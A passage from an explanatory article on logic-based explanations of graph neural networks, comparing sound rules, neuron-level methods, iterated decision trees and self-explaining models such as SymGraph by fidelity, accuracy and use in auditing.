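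Some of the sound rules are absurd. In the university data, the networks had learned that everything is a publication, and on FB237v1 an average of 29 rules had no conditions. Test accuracy had not exposed these faults. Because the rules are sound, the faults must be in the networks, whereas an absurd rule from GraphTrail or LogicXGNN could always be the explainer's mistake.

Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule to explain each prediction. The rule lists everything within reach of the node and adds that there are no further neighbours, which prevents dilution. In the atom example, it might require a nitrogen with exactly one neighbour, an oxygen. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, or 11 when the researchers used a simple sound rule wherever one applied. These rules are local explanations, so they would not replace a class rule.

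These results do not yet give a post hoc guarantee for the molecular networks in the earlier experiments, which have negative weights and classify whole graphs. Retraining those networks under the restriction would produce different networks. Morris and Horrocks note that there is only empirical evidence that other logical explainers, including GraphTrail and the iterated decision tree, are approximately faithful.

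### Explaining a network or replacing it

Some methods stay closer to the network's internal units than class rules do. GCNeuron uses logic to describe what individual neurons respond to, then gives each neuron an importance score. Geng and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it doesn't produce explicit rules for classes. INSIDE-GNN finds *activation rules*, which are sets of entries in a hidden layer that tend to be active together in graphs of one class. These methods can show where in the network a pattern appears, but users still have to work out how the patterns combine into a decision.

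Iterated decision trees, by contrast, rely more on the data. For each layer of the GNN, Pluska and colleagues build a table with one row per node and columns such as "number of oxygen neighbours". A small decision tree learns to predict the GNN's next embeddings from this table. Groups of its leaves become new properties that the next tree can count. The last tree uses counts or shares over the whole graph to predict the class the GNN outputs.

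The GNN guides every step, but the stated aim is a readable classifier for the data. The trees were often more accurate than the GNNs, and clearly more accurate when the true rule was a formula they could express. This improves prediction but lowers fidelity, since a tree can be more accurate than the GNN only by disagreeing with it. Pluska and colleagues found that different GNNs agreed with each other more than a GNN agreed with its own tree, and concluded that GNNs and trees work differently.

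On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, the tree reduced to a single test: a graph with more than 12 nodes is in class 0. This rule is over 99% accurate, and no rule about small subgraphs could express the pattern so simply. This matters because any network trained on the dataset might be exploiting size. But the rule can't exactly describe a GCN with mean pooling, because such a network gives the same output for a ring of 8 identical atoms and a ring of 16, and the rule puts them in different classes.

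The rule for BAMultiShapes also doesn't include the expected concepts of houses, wheels and grids. It assigns a graph to class 0 if more than 31.2% of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and at least 15 nodes have fewer than two. The rule probably works because planted shapes leave fewer nodes with a single neighbour. For other datasets, Pluska and colleagues had trouble extracting any meaningful explanations.

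The remaining option is to make the model itself readable. LogiX-GIN (Ragno et al., 2025) builds logical constraints into the layers of a GNN. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng and colleagues argue that such networks still can't distinguish graphs that the 1-WL test can't, and that they take a lot of computation to train. Their system, SymGraph, replaces the neural network with a decision tree over predicate counts. An evolutionary search decides how finely to divide each neighbourhood shape by its features, with a penalty for creating too many predicates.

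Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph is more accurate than existing self-explaining networks and trains 10 to 100 times faster, using only ordinary processors. Its patterns can be written in SMARTS, the notation chemists use to search for substructures, and on Mutagenicity and BBBP they matched relationships experts already knew. Replacing the final decision tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, improves generalisation but gives users a ranking of important predicates instead of a rule.

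A readable model is the better choice for someone who only needs good predictions and the reasons for them, provided the model is accurate enough. The rule is the classifier, so its fidelity is 100% by definition, and grounding it only requires describing each predicate clearly.

A readable model trained on the same data does not help someone who has to audit a network already in use. A hospital or regulator wants to know which patients or molecules that network gets wrong, and the readable model makes its own mistakes. For example, GLGExplainer's formula revealed that a network misclassified every BAMultiShapes training graph with three shapes. A readable model might have classified those graphs correctly, in which case its rule would not have revealed the fault.
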